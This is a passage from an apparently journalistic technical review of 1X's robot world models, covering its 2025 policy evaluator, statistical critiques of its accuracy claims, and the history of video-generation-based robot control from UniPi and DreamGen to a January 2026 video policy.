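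An improvement of 3.6 dB, two and a half times Revontuli's lead over Duke, brought no visible benefit for control. The differences in success are small enough to be chance, so this doesn't show that sharper predictions make a robot worse. 1X had a similar problem with policies, because a policy's error in matching an expert's movements was a poor predictor of its real performance.

### The prizes and the missing stage

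The named winners' prizes were smaller than the original ones. OpenDriveLab (2025) lists $3,000 for the CVPR champion, Duke, and a $500 travel grant for the team Shortnapse. At ICCV, Revontuli won both the $3,000 champion prize and a $5,000 innovation award. OpenDriveLab's page doesn't show whether the teams have received the money.

There is no sign that anyone won the original $10,000 compression prize. The leaderboard on the GitHub page listed only 1X's own two baselines. When 1X changed the tokeniser in March 2025, it promised to honour the old offer for another six months, but only for entries that scored below 8.0 with MAGVIT2. The original $10,000 sampling prize seems to have lapsed without a contest, since 1X extended only the compression offer and didn't open the server for entries until March 2025, as part of the new competition.

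The evaluation stage apparently never opened. In November 2024, 1X told contestants to stay tuned for details. OpenDriveLab's description of the 2025 contest still mentioned the "evaluation ability" of entries, but its leaderboards covered only compression and sampling, as did 1X's CVPR slides. The evaluation stage was still listed as "upcoming" on GitHub.

The evaluation stage would also have been the hardest to organise. 1X would have needed to give outsiders several working policies and run each one on real robots often enough to know the correct ranking, the slow work that the simulator was supposed to replace. GigaAI, a Chinese company, included a track for world models as policy evaluators in a 2026 contest, with people scoring the generated videos from 0 to 3. In June 2025, 1X published its own tests of whether a world model could pick the better of two policies.

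## Could the 2025 model tell which robot policy was better?

In June 2025, 1X reported that its new world model, the 2025 evaluator, could usually predict which of two policies would do better on a real robot. The published results suggest this is true, but they come from one simple task on the older robot, EVE. 1X did not say how often the evaluator picked the wrong policy.

1X wanted to test its Redwood policy, which it had announced six days earlier. According to 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025), Redwood has 160 million parameters and runs on NEO's own graphics chip about five times a second. It receives the owner's request, camera images, and joint positions and forces. It controls NEO's legs and pelvis as well as its arms and hands, so NEO can bend down for a toy or lean into a heavy door. 1X trained it on recordings from both robots, including some from employees' homes. In its post about the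 evaluator, 1X wrote that physically testing each policy in every situation that could arise in a home "would take several lifetimes".

The technical report refers to the policies it compared by labels such as Policy 1 and Policy A, so it is unclear whether any of them was a version of Redwood.

### From four seconds of video to a score

1X describes an evaluator that works on four-second clips. One encoder compresses the opening camera frames into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the policy's proposed movements. A large network, the backbone, combines the two and predicts a compressed description of the full clip. One decoder turns that description into video, and another turns it into a value, a single number for how well the attempt is going.

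1X trained the model on a very large collection of web video and then on recordings of its own robots. EVE and NEO have different joints, but the encoder processes their movements before they reach the backbone, so a single backbone can learn from both. Later work gives some support for mixing general and robot video. When GigaWorld Team and colleagues added internet and physics videos to their robot recordings, their model's average quality score rose from 0.565 to 0.614, although the robot arm's path became slightly less accurate.

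The 2024 simulator had no published way of scoring an attempt. To add one, 1X labelled recorded attempts as successes or failures. The last frame of a success has the value +1, and the last frame of a failure has −1. Earlier frames get values closer to zero, which 1X calculates by discounting backwards from the end. If *y* is the final label, *T* is the time of the last frame and γ is a number a little below 1, the usual formula is

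*v*(*t*) = γ^(*T* − *t*) · *y*.

1X doesn't give its value for γ. If γ were 0.9 per second, a frame two seconds before a successful drop would have a value of 0.81, and one ten seconds before it would have 0.35. A model trained on such labels learns to make confident predictions only near the end of an attempt, when the object is about to fall into the right place or is already on the floor.

The value is useful because four seconds is often too short to show the outcome. A clip may end while the arm is still carrying an object, but the value can indicate whether the object is likely to arrive. 1X doesn't say whether it also joined clips to cover whole attempts.

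The model predicts the value with a separate decoder, so the value can be accurate even when the video is not. For example, the model might learn that a hesitant approach usually ends in a failed grasp, and correctly predict the failure while drawing the object in the wrong place. 1X's accuracy figures measure the value, so they are weak evidence of how realistic the videos are.

### The air fryer, the drop station and the shelf

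1X's main measure was outcome accuracy, the share of attempts whose success or failure the model predicts correctly. (1X calls this "alignment".) Random guessing would score 50%. The company measured it on three tasks:

- Airfryer: NEO pulls out the tray of an air fryer with its right hand, picks up an object from a cutting board with its left, drops it in and pushes the tray back. A mistake at any step counts as a failure.
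- Arcade: EVE picks up an object with either gripper and drops it into an opening at the top of a station.
- Shelf: EVE follows an instruction to move an object from one of four compartments to another and must leave it standing upright. It often has to pass the object from one gripper to the other.

For Airfryer and Arcade, 1X trained versions of the model on between 10% and 100% of its data for the task, with equal numbers of successes and failures. Outcome accuracy rose with the amount of data on both tasks. The videos also improved. With little data, the air fryer and its tray moved as one solid object, so pulling the handle dragged the whole appliance off the counter. With more data, the tray slid out of the base.

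These curves show that the model can learn a task from recordings of that task. 1X used Shelf to test whether recordings of one task also help with another, which would be more useful for a home robot. A model trained on about 216 million video tokens from Shelf had an outcome accuracy of 63.06%. When 1X added about 1.46 billion tokens from Arcade, nearly seven times as many, accuracy rose to 71.17%. 1X attributes the gain to knowledge the tasks share, such as how a gripper closes on an object and what happens when things collide.

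The gain may be less certain than it looks when reported to two decimal places. If every attempt counted equally, the smallest test set that could produce both percentages has 111 attempts, with 70 correct predictions before and 79 after. 1X doesn't state the test set's size, which could also be a multiple of 111. But with 111 attempts, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so an improvement of eight points could be luck. The evidence would be stronger if the second model had kept nearly all of the first one's correct answers and added about nine. Arcade is also similar to Shelf, since both have EVE picking up an object and putting it somewhere, so the result doesn't show that Arcade data would help NEO with a door or a dishwasher.

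### Why the model needed to see failures

1X compared several sources of training data, including teleoperation, robots playing with objects without a set task, and videos of people. It found that recordings of policies acting on their own improved outcome accuracy most, and that the recordings of failures were critical.

Without failures in its training data, the model's predictions were too optimistic. In its videos, objects moved into easier positions, grippers grasped things that were out of reach, and obstacles got in the way less than they should have. One would expect this from a model trained mostly on successful attempts, where a hand closing near a mug nearly always lifts it.

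1X found that having teleoperators fail on purpose did not help the model recognise the difficult failures, and says the staged failures had "obvious biases". A person pretending to miss a mug may miss it by ten centimetres, whereas a policy might touch the rim and knock it over. 1X gives no accuracy figures for any of these comparisons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Other researchers have since found the same optimism in other world models. *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for such models, includes a case in which a real robot fails to lift a milk carton but the world model generates a clean lift from the same episode. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect on success rates with four policies in a physics simulator. The best-fit line for its baseline model's predictions implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one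 with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The error is larger for weak policies because they have more failures that the model can wrongly show as successes, but the better policy in this example still scores much higher.

Later work complicates 1X's advice about which failures to collect. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations partway through, for instance by opening the gripper too soon, then carried out the altered movements to see whether the attempt really failed. With equal numbers of failures in training, the model separated good movements from bad ones much better when it was trained on the altered demonstrations than on fresh policy failures. The average difference in value between successful and failing movements was 0.124 with the former and 0.014 with the latter.

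This result is compatible with 1X's finding about staged failures, because nobody acted out mistakes in Xu and colleagues' data. Each altered attempt also began exactly like a successful one, so the model could learn which change in movement had caused the failure. The result still suggests that autonomous failures are not always the best kind. However, on the main simulated test, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

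### Blind tests on a real robot

To find out whether the evaluator could rank policies, 1X needed reliable results from a real robot. It used the Arcade task. EVE worked for ten minutes at a time, and an operator reset the object, a cube, if the robot missed three grasps in a row or got into a state from which it could not recover. 1X then calculated

score = (successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts.

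If EVE makes 40 attempts, succeeds in 20 and needs three resets, its score is (20 − 9 + 12) / 40 = 0.575. Each reset cancels three successes, which makes sense for a product meant to work without an employee standing by.

1X says the score also rewards more frequent attempts, but the printed formula does not do this. It divides 0.3 × attempts by the number of attempts, which adds 0.3 to every policy's score and so can't change their order. A policy that works twice as fast, with 80 attempts, 40 successes and six resets, also scores 0.575. Either 1X used a different formula in practice or its scores did not depend on speed.

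The tests were double-blind, so the people involved did not know which policy was running. 1X chose a policy at random for each run and added up the results afterwards. Within each experiment, it used the same robot in the same setting for every test. This deals with Jang's Friday problem, because changes in the room affect both policies. 1X designed these tests carefully, but it was less careful with the evaluator's own published results, for which it gives no sample sizes.

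### Which policies did the evaluator prefer?

1X first used the evaluator to choose between checkpoints from the same training run, and did this for two policy designs. A checkpoint with a significantly higher predicted success rate was also likely to score higher on the robot. The predicted and real differences were not always the same size. An exact match was very unlikely because the evaluator predicted a success rate, while the real score also included resets.

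It then compared whole designs, which gives more data, because each design has many checkpoints:

- Image encoder: 1X tried a smaller and a larger version of the network that processes a policy's camera images, called ViT-B and ViT-L. It took the most promising checkpoint of each. The evaluator preferred the larger network, and so did the real test.
- Joint positions: 1X trained a policy with and without information about the current positions of the robot's joints. The evaluator predicted that the information would help, and the real scores agreed. (Redwood has this input.)
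- Choosing a movement: 1X compared two ways of picking a movement from the range that a policy considers likely, which it calls "mu-only" and "max-conf". It doesn't define them, but μ usually stands for an average, so "mu-only" probably means taking the average movement. The evaluator slightly preferred "mu-only" for all four policy designs, and 1X says this "generally" held on the robot.

The image-encoder result is a single correct choice between two options, and random guessing would be correct half the time. For joint positions, 1X says in its post that it ran real tests on the checkpoints the evaluator rated highest and lowest. This saves robot time, but telling the best from the worst is easier than choosing between several good checkpoints, which is what an engineer usually has to do before putting a policy in customers' homes.

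The result for choosing movements looks stronger because it held for all four designs, but the same evaluator scored all four, so the results aren't independent. Even with independent results, all four would favour the same method about one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. If average movements are smoother and the evaluator overrates smooth movements, it will score "mu-only" higher every time, whether or not the robot does better. Only the real tests can rule this out, and 1X does not say how many of them disagreed with the evaluator.

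1X describes the overall agreement between the evaluator's predictions and real results as "high correlation" but gives no correlation coefficient in the text. Its graphs provide some evidence for the claim by showing real scores beside predicted ones.

### Can 70% accuracy pick the better policy 90% of the time?

1X says that a world model with 70% outcome accuracy can pick the better of two checkpoints with "90% success" when their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. The model can be more reliable at comparing checkpoints than at judging single attempts because it only has to put their totals in the right order, and much of the random error averages out over many attempts.

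1X published neither a derivation nor a sample size, so the calculation here is a reconstruction. Suppose the evaluator is right 70% of the time about both successes and failures, and its errors are independent. If a policy's real success rate is *p*, the evaluator will report a success rate of

*q* = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*.

A policy's apparent success rate combines the successes the model recognises with the failures it mistakes for successes. A policy that really succeeds 65% of the time appears to succeed 56% of the time, while one that succeeds 50% of the time still appears to succeed 50% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to six.

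To be 90% sure of getting the two in the right order, the expected gap must be about 1.28 times its standard error. The number of rollouts needed for each policy is therefore

*n* = (1.28 / 0.06)² × (0.56 × 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 226,

or roughly 230. With only 20 rollouts per policy, the evaluator would pick the better one about 65% of the time, and with 100, about 80%. With 1,000 it would almost never be wrong. So 1X's claim is plausible if it used a few hundred rollouts per policy, but 70% accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it.

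On a real robot, where an observer can see whether an attempt succeeded, about 35 attempts per policy would give the same confidence. The evaluator needs more than six times as many, but generated attempts don't occupy a robot or require anyone to put the cube back.

A 90% chance of being right is also respectable by the standards of robotics research. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) analyzes a real test in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. Despite the 19-point gap, there was an 11% chance that the apparently worse policy was better. The usual scientific standard, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, is much stricter and would require about 1,100 rollouts per policy under the same assumptions. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, gives a roughly similar estimate of 600 to 1,500 pairs of attempts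 for a five-point difference.

1X adds in its post that the evaluator can start both policies from identical states, which should make a verdict more certain. This is true if some starting positions are harder than others, because neither policy can then score lower just by getting more of the hard ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) likewise says that real tests need fewer trials when attempts are run in matched pairs than when they are run as two separate groups.

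More rollouts don't help if the evaluator's errors favour one policy, as the 2024 simulator's floating plates would have favoured a careless one. In the example above, the evaluator counts 30% of each policy's failures as successes. Suppose it instead counts 42% of the worse policy's failures as successes, because that policy tends to fail narrowly, letting the cube slip just before the opening. Both policies then appear to succeed 56% of the time. Above 42%, the worse policy scores higher, and more rollouts would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong choice.

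*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, an earlier version of *WorldGym*, found that their model underrated the kinds of movement it had trained on and overrated unfamiliar ones. A new policy could therefore look better than an old one when it isn't. In their tests, the model still ranked the policies correctly despite this bias.

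1X's emphasis on autonomous failures partly protects against this problem, because the evaluator is trained on mistakes that real policies make. But each new policy makes its own mistakes, so the company would have to keep running new policies on real robots to record them.

### New objects, long walks and real homes

1X says the model has trouble with unfamiliar objects and with walking. For example, it badly predicted how a plant it had not seen in training would respond to the robot. When NEO walks, the model gets the position of the robot's lower body slightly wrong with each step, and the errors add up, so it is not suitable for testing long trips around a house.

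The weakness with new objects affects one of the best uses that 1X proposed. If NEO failed to make coffee in a customer's home because it had never seen that brand of machine, engineers could save the scene and check whether the next policy would succeed from the same starting point. Over time they would collect real failures and test every new policy on all of them, which would be much better than rebuilding each customer's kitchen. But the coffee machine that caused the failure may well be new to the world model too, so its predictions would be least reliable for the cases engineers most need to test.

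All the published ranking tests used Arcade, which is an EVE task. 1X measured outcome accuracy for NEO on the air fryer but did not report comparing two NEO policies in the evaluator and then on the robot. NEO has legs and more complicated hands, and a home contains far more objects than a drop station. 1X acknowledged it would have to move from testing individual tasks to the "wider, more ambiguous" range of work in homes.

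### Did the idea work for anyone else?

Other groups have published larger tests of ranking robot policies inside video models. They used their own models and robots, so their results can't confirm 1X's numbers, but they show that the approach can work.

The closest study in time came from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, to follow the movements of a two-armed robot. They tested eight policy checkpoints on five tabletop tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video ended in success. The predicted success rates were too low, but the predicted ranking closely matched the real one. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials, including tests with changed backgrounds and unfamiliar objects. Every policy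 did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference for the model to detect.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared its scores for eight policies with a public leaderboard of real-robot results. It generated 4,186 rollouts, about 520 per policy, and used an AI model to score each one from 0 to 5. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The evaluation took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Agreement improved with more rollouts, as expected from the arithmetic for 1X's evaluator.

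These rollouts lasted 30 seconds, much longer than 1X's clips. Length matters because a model that generates each clip from the last one carries its errors forward. GigaWorld Team and colleagues found that general video models often produced a plausible first few seconds, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. They concluded that, for testing policies, following the robot's movements accurately over a long rollout matters more than looking realistic over a short one.

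*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from NVIDIA, the robotics company Physical Intelligence and several universities, tested a model on a task outside its training data. The researchers trained the model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table by sorting utensils and rubbish into their places. They then ran seven policies inside the model and on the real robot, and human judges scored the videos without knowing which were real. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.984 on the familiar task, and fell to 0.870 when the researchers swapped the destinations of the utensils and the rubbish.

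Their ranking errors grew more sharply. For each result, Tseng and colleagues found the most serious ranking mistake and measured the gap between the two real success rates. The average gap was two percentage points on the familiar task and 17 on the swapped one, even though the objects and basic movements were the same. The 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 15-point gap in 1X's claim.

To catch rollouts that were going wrong, their model could also act as an inverse dynamics model and estimate the movements from its own generated frames. If the estimate differed too much from the movements the policy had requested, the program stopped the rollout before the error could spread.

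## Where did the idea of turning generated video into robot movement come from?

Tseng and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model to check generated videos, while the January 2026 video policy uses one to control a robot. 1X did not invent this method and says in its January post that it followed "existing works like DreamGen and UniPi", both from outside the company. A year before the announcement, NVIDIA had also published a model that turned written instructions into videos of 1X's EVE robot.

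### From movements to video, and from video to movements

Let *z₀* be the current camera image, *Z* the images that follow, *A* the robot's movements and *c* a written instruction. Leaving aside its success score, the 2025 evaluator computes

*p*(*Z* | *z₀*, *A*).

The 2026 video policy computes

*p*(*Z* | *z₀*, *c*), then *A* = *g*(*z₀*, *Z*),

where *g* is the IDM. The movements are an input to the evaluator but the output of the video policy.

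Suppose NEO faces a closed drawer whose handle is 40 centimetres in front of its hand. An engineer gives the evaluator the camera image and a list of movements: move forward 40 centimetres, close the fingers, and move back 20 centimetres. An accurate evaluator generates a video in which the drawer slides open.

The video policy receives the same image and the words "open the drawer". It generates a video in which NEO's hand reaches the handle and pulls. The IDM then compares each frame with a later one. If the hand is ten centimetres closer to the drawer in the later frame, the IDM estimates how NEO's shoulder and elbow must turn to produce that change. NEO performs the estimated movements in order.

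As with the mug, the video can look successful and still get the distance wrong. If the generated hand reaches the handle after only 35 centimetres, the IDM correctly estimates 35 centimetres, and NEO closes its fingers before reaching the real handle. The mistake is in the video, so a better IDM would not help. It also would not help if the generated drawer slid open before the fingers touched it, because the IDM estimates how the arm moved and does not check whether that movement could have opened the drawer. 1X found that attempts based on bad videos succeeded close to 0% of the time, and that the real hand sometimes stopped short or went too far even when the video looked successful.

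### Learning from aimless movement

An IDM learns from pairs of camera frames and the movements the robot made between them. If NEO waves its arm over a counter for no reason, its sensors still record exactly how the joints turned, so the recording is a good training example for the IDM. A policy trained on the same recording would learn to wave. This is why 1X could train its own IDM on unfiltered recordings that include random motion.

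Aimless movement may even be more useful than successful tasks, because it takes the arm through more positions. A robot that has only picked up cups has few recordings of its hand above its head, which would be needed to turn a generated video of it opening a high cupboard into movement. The recordings also have to come from the right robot, because a video of a person doesn't include NEO's joint angles. And video doesn't show everything that matters in a task, since a firm grip on a handle can look the same as a loose one.

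*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), an OpenAI paper about the game Minecraft, gives another reason why an IDM needs less data than a policy. A policy has only past frames to work from and must infer what the player intends, while an IDM also has the frames that follow. If a hand hovers between two drawers, the past frames don't show which one to open, but the later frames available to an IDM show the hand moving left. According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), OpenAI trained its IDM on about 2,000 hours of expert play and used it to label the actions in 70,000 hours of other footage. OpenAI then trained a policy on those labelled videos.

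### UniPi

OpenAI's IDM could only interpret existing videos. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) paired an IDM with a model that generates the video. The resulting system, UniPi, takes a camera image and an instruction, generates a video of the task and converts it into movements. NVIDIA's overview of such systems, *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, calls UniPi "a pioneering paper for this direction".

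Du and colleagues wanted a planning method that would work for many robots. A list of joint angles for one arm can't be used on an arm with different joints, but a video of a drawer opening has the same format whichever arm pulls it. Only the IDM depends on the particular robot. The written instruction also replaces a reward function, a formula for scoring the robot's progress that engineers would otherwise have to write for each task.

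UniPi's video generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. It generates a few widely spaced frames as a rough plan, then fills in the frames between them. The video begins from the real camera image. Without that image, the video drifted away from the scene in front of the robot, and UniPi completed 13% of simple placements in a simulated block-placing task, compared with 52% when the image was included.

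The full version of UniPi did better still. An arm had to pick up a white block, colour it by placing it in a bowl, and put it where the instruction said, such as to the right of a cyan block. The team trained UniPi on 200,000 videos covering 70% of the instructions and also tested it on the remaining 30%. On the new instructions, it completed 60% of simple placements and 46% of placements relative to another block. Among four models that predicted movements without generating a video, the best scores were 13% and 10%.

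These differences are large, but they come from a simulator with simple blocks. The evidence about real robots and internet video was much thinner. Du and colleagues pretrained a generator on 14 million captioned videos and many more captioned images, then fine-tuned it on about 5,800 videos of a real robot arm. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task was complete, but no arm carried out the resulting plans. The classifier accepted 77.1% of the videos, compared with 72.6% for a generator that had not trained on internet data. However, a last frame can show an open drawer even if no real hand could have opened it the way the video showed.

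UniPi was also slow, taking up to a minute to generate a highly realistic video. To save computing time, the simulated arm made all its planned movements without looking again, which engineers call open-loop control. If a real drawer stuck halfway, an open-loop robot would keep pulling its hand back as planned, while a closed-loop robot would see the stuck drawer and make a new plan. Du and colleagues also warned that the video model might invent objects when it can't see the whole scene. A robot in a home usually can't, because most things are inside cupboards.

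Researchers soon combined UniPi's method with first-person video of people, as 1X later did. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a version of UniPi that was trained first on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, and then on robot recordings. This version was built for comparison with another method.

Still, the approach took years to become popular. NVIDIA's overview attributes much of the delay to cost, estimating that pretraining UniPi's generator took about 1.7 × 10²³ calculations, well beyond the budget of most robotics laboratories. Later teams could start from open video models such as Wan, which Revontuli adapted for 1X's contest.

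### NVIDIA's text-conditioned model of EVE

In January 2025, NVIDIA released Cosmos, a family of general video models for robotics and self-driving cars. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes, as examples, two adapted versions that took a camera image from 1X's robot EVE and a written instruction, then generated a video of EVE following it. The prompts included folding a green piece of fabric and taking a box from a warehouse shelf. These NVIDIA models are early published examples of text-conditioned models of a 1X robot.

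NVIDIA's Cosmos-1X dataset contained about 200 hours of video from EVE's viewpoint, showing tasks such as cleaning tables and folding clothes. NVIDIA selected about 12,000 episodes of one to nine seconds each and gave each one a one-sentence instruction, which another AI model then expanded. The models therefore used at most about 30 hours of the footage.

Ten people compared the results with videos from VideoLDM, an older video model that NVIDIA had fine-tuned on the same data. They watched the videos in pairs, without knowing which model had generated which, and judged whether each video followed the instruction, whether objects disappeared, whether imaginary ones appeared, and whether the robot could reasonably plan from the video. On this last, overall question, they preferred NVIDIA's seven-billion-parameter model 78.3% of the time and VideoLDM 13.0% of the time.

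Those percentages match 18 and three of the 23 test episodes, presumably with ties in the other two. The preference is clear even in such a small test, but the comparison was with an older model, VideoLDM. Some of the 18 preferred videos could still have shown a grasp that EVE's gripper could not perform.

NVIDIA's system generated video of EVE but had no inverse dynamics model (IDM) to recover the robot's movements from it. The *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* paper listed planning and policy training as untested future uses. So only the video-generation half of the January 2026 method existed for EVE a year earlier. NVIDIA also trained action-conditioned models, but on recordings of a robot arm rather than EVE. In June 2025, 1X cited the Cosmos paper as an example of steering a desktop arm with low-level commands, which was closer to the evaluator 1X was building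 than to the January 2026 method.

### Other joint work in 2025

1X and NVIDIA had already worked together on the contest's Cosmos tokens. On 18 March 2025, 1X (2025) announced a wider research collaboration with NVIDIA's GEAR Lab, the group that published DreamGen two months later. To prepare a demonstration for a keynote by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, the teams spent a week in a 1X employee's home teaching NEO Gamma to pick up a cup, pass it to the other hand and put it in a dishwasher. 1X gave NVIDIA access to recordings from 1X's offices and employees' homes, along with software for running models developed outside 1X on NEO five times a second.

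The dishwasher policy was a version of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for humanoids, and did not generate video. In NVIDIA's announcement, Børnich called GR00T N1 "a major breakthrough for robot reasoning and skills". 1X was more modest in its own post and presented the task as a good way to check that another laboratory's code worked on the robot.

On the same day, NVIDIA (2025) stated that 1X "is using Cosmos Predict and Cosmos Transfer" to train NEO Gamma. Cosmos Predict generates video from text, images or other video, while Cosmos Transfer turns inputs such as depth maps into realistic video. If 1X used Cosmos Predict with text prompts, it was working with text-conditioned video at least ten months before its January announcement. But NVIDIA gave no details, and 1X's post about the collaboration doesn't mention Cosmos. 1X's *Developing NEO’s AI Using NVIDIA’s Robotics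 Platform* (2026) also leaves Cosmos out of the NVIDIA tools it describes. The January post doesn't resolve the question because it doesn't name the video model that 1X started from.

1X may have learned the method during its work with GEAR Lab, but UniPi had been public for two years by then, and DreamGen lists no authors affiliated with 1X.

### DreamGen

UniPi generated a video each time it needed a plan. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMGEN*, instead generated videos in advance and used them to train a policy. (Joel Jang of NVIDIA is a different person from Eric Jang of 1X.) Their method has four steps:

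1. Fine-tune a general video model, usually Wan 2.1, on recordings of people teleoperating the robot. The team used LoRA (the technique behind Revontuli's contest entry) so that the model would forget less of what it had learned from internet video.
2. Give the model a photo of a starting scene and an instruction, and have it generate many videos of the robot doing the task.
3. Use an IDM to estimate the movements in each video. It looks at two frames, predicts the series of movements between them, shifts forward by one frame and repeats.
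4. Train a policy on the generated videos and the estimated movements, as if they were real recordings.

The IDM received no instruction and no joint positions, because the team wanted it to learn only how the robot moves.

In the main test, the team had 2,884 recordings of GR1, a humanoid made by Fourier, picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. The fine-tuned video model generated 50 videos for each of 14 tasks that called for other kinds of movement. The team then trained GR00T N1 on these videos alone and tested it on the real robot. Its average score was 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for a version trained only on the pick-and-place recordings.

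| New task | Pick-and-place recordings only | Generated videos | What earned half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a keyboard | 0% | 90% | Moving to the keyboard |
| Water flowers | 50% | 95% | Grasping the bottle |
| Pour water | 40% | 55% | Picking up the bottle |
| Use a vacuum cleaner | 0% | 55% | Picking it up |
| Iron a shirt | 0% | 20% | Grasping the iron |
| Close a lunchbox | 0% | 10% | Touching the lid |

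Jang and colleagues call these figures success rates, but the figures include partial credit. The robot had ten attempts at each task, so 20% for ironing means two points out of ten. It might have earned them by pressing the shirt twice, or by grasping the iron four times without ironing anything. The keyboard result is much more convincing, because to score nine points the robot must have completed the task at least eight times.

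The team also tested the method in ten places where it had taken starting photos but recorded no teleoperation. Across familiar and new kinds of task there, the policy scored 28.5%, and the version without generated videos scored zero. This is a large gain, given that the recordings covered only one type of task in one room. But the comparison is with having no examples at all, and a policy trained on real examples could do considerably better.

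In another of the team's experiments, generated videos helped when real recordings were scarce, but not as much as adding more real recordings. On four tasks, including hammering and folding, GR00T N1 scored 37% after training on a small number of real recordings, usually ten per task. Adding 300 generated videos per task raised this to 46%. With 100 real recordings per task and no generated videos, it scored 69%.

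Jang and colleagues also looked for the source of DreamGen's failures by replaying the IDM's movements in a simulated copy of GR1. They concluded that most of the problems came from the generated videos, not from the IDM. In a separate benchmark, people checked whether videos of new tasks followed their instructions. The best of four fine-tuned video models passed a little over 70% of the time, and the worst 15%. Two automatic graders rejected nearly all the videos that three of the models made before fine-tuning. Under the grading instructions, a video failed if it showed human hands in place of robot arms, a mistake one would expect from a model trained mostly on videos of people.

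### Training on a video or acting on it

DreamGen trains a separate policy on generated videos, while 1X's system directly executes the movements it recovers from a generated video. In this respect, 1X's method is closer to UniPi, although its inverse dynamics model (IDM) follows DreamGen's two-frame design.

With DreamGen, somebody has to photograph starting scenes, generate dozens of videos and train a policy before the robot can attempt a new task such as ironing. 1X's robot can try as soon as it has one video. This makes direct execution the more natural way to turn any prompt into action, but the robot has to wait for the video after each request. Jang and colleagues separated video generation from robot control partly because the best video models were too slow to run alongside a policy in real time. Generating one of their larger datasets, with 240,000 examples, took 54 hours on 1,500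 NVIDIA chips, or about 20 minutes of one chip's time per example.

Errors in a generated video also do more harm when the robot executes the video directly. If five of DreamGen's 50 ironing videos show the iron in the wrong place, the other 45 can still teach the policy roughly where to reach. The trained policy can then use camera images of the real iron to adjust as the robot moves. When 1X's robot acts on a single video with the iron in the wrong place, it reaches for the wrong place. DreamGen's 43.2% is therefore weak evidence of how often direct execution would succeed, and UniPi's results came from simulated arms. 1X needed its own tests to show that the method worked on a real humanoid.

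In UniPi, the video influences the movements but not vice versa, so the generated video can show something the arm can't do. Newer systems are designed to link the two more closely. According to NVIDIA's overview, LingBot-VA (2026) feeds its generated movements back into the video model and keeps checking the real scene, while DreamZero (2026) generates video and movements together. *EgoGeneralist* (2026) describes a single model, trained on first-person recordings, that can generate video from movements and estimate movements from video.

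## How does the January 2026 system work, and what did 1X's tests show?

Like UniPi, the 2026 video policy uses one model to generate a video and an inverse dynamics model (IDM) to turn it into movements. 1X tested the system on eight tasks, with 30 attempts at each. NEO succeeded at least once on six of them, but failed every attempt to pour cereal or draw a smiley face.

### Teaching a video model about NEO

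Text-to-video models such as Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora already make realistic clips. But 1X says a robot can't simply follow them, because the viewpoint may not match NEO's camera, the generated arm may move in ways that NEO's joints don't allow, and objects may jump from one place to another.

1X therefore took a general video model with 14 billion parameters and trained it further in two stages. The first stage used video of people. After it, the model could generate video of objects being handled but struggled to show NEO handling them. The second stage taught the model what NEO looks like and how NEO moves.

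| Part of the system | Training data | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Video model, pretraining | Web video, amount undisclosed | How people and objects move |
| Video model, middle stage | 900 hours of egocentric human video | How hands do tasks, seen from the first person |
| Video model, fine-tuning | 70 hours of robot data | NEO's appearance and movement |
| IDM | 400 hours of unfiltered robot data | Which movements lead from one frame to another |

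The 70 hours have little variety. By 1X's count, 69.4% of the segments showed NEO picking something up and 29.3% showed it putting something down. If the segments were about the same length, everything else took up less than an hour. 1X also kept only tabletop scenes with NEO's hands in view. NEO can hardly have learned to iron a shirt or open a sliding door from this stage of training, so that knowledge must have come mainly from the web video, the human video or both.

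Uniform data may also have held the system back. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) describes NVIDIA's DreamZero, another robot policy built on a 14-billion-parameter video model. The researchers found that varied robot recordings worked better than the same number of hours of repeated tasks. They used about 500 hours of real-world data, close to 1X's total of 470 hours if the 70 hours for the video model and the 400 for the IDM don't overlap. Both totals are far below the tens of thousands of hours that 1X says vision-language-action models need.

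1X's collection of human video was small compared with some others. *DreamDojo*, a robot world model presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video, nearly 50 times as much.

By June, 1X wanted to go beyond adapting a general model. When it opened its World Model Lab that month, 1X (2026) wrote that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem", and Børnich said that the fastest way to full autonomy was to pretrain the company's own video models. 1X planned to include human, simulated and robot data from the start. It credited the January results with persuading the company to expand the work.

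### Longer captions and a test for checkpoints

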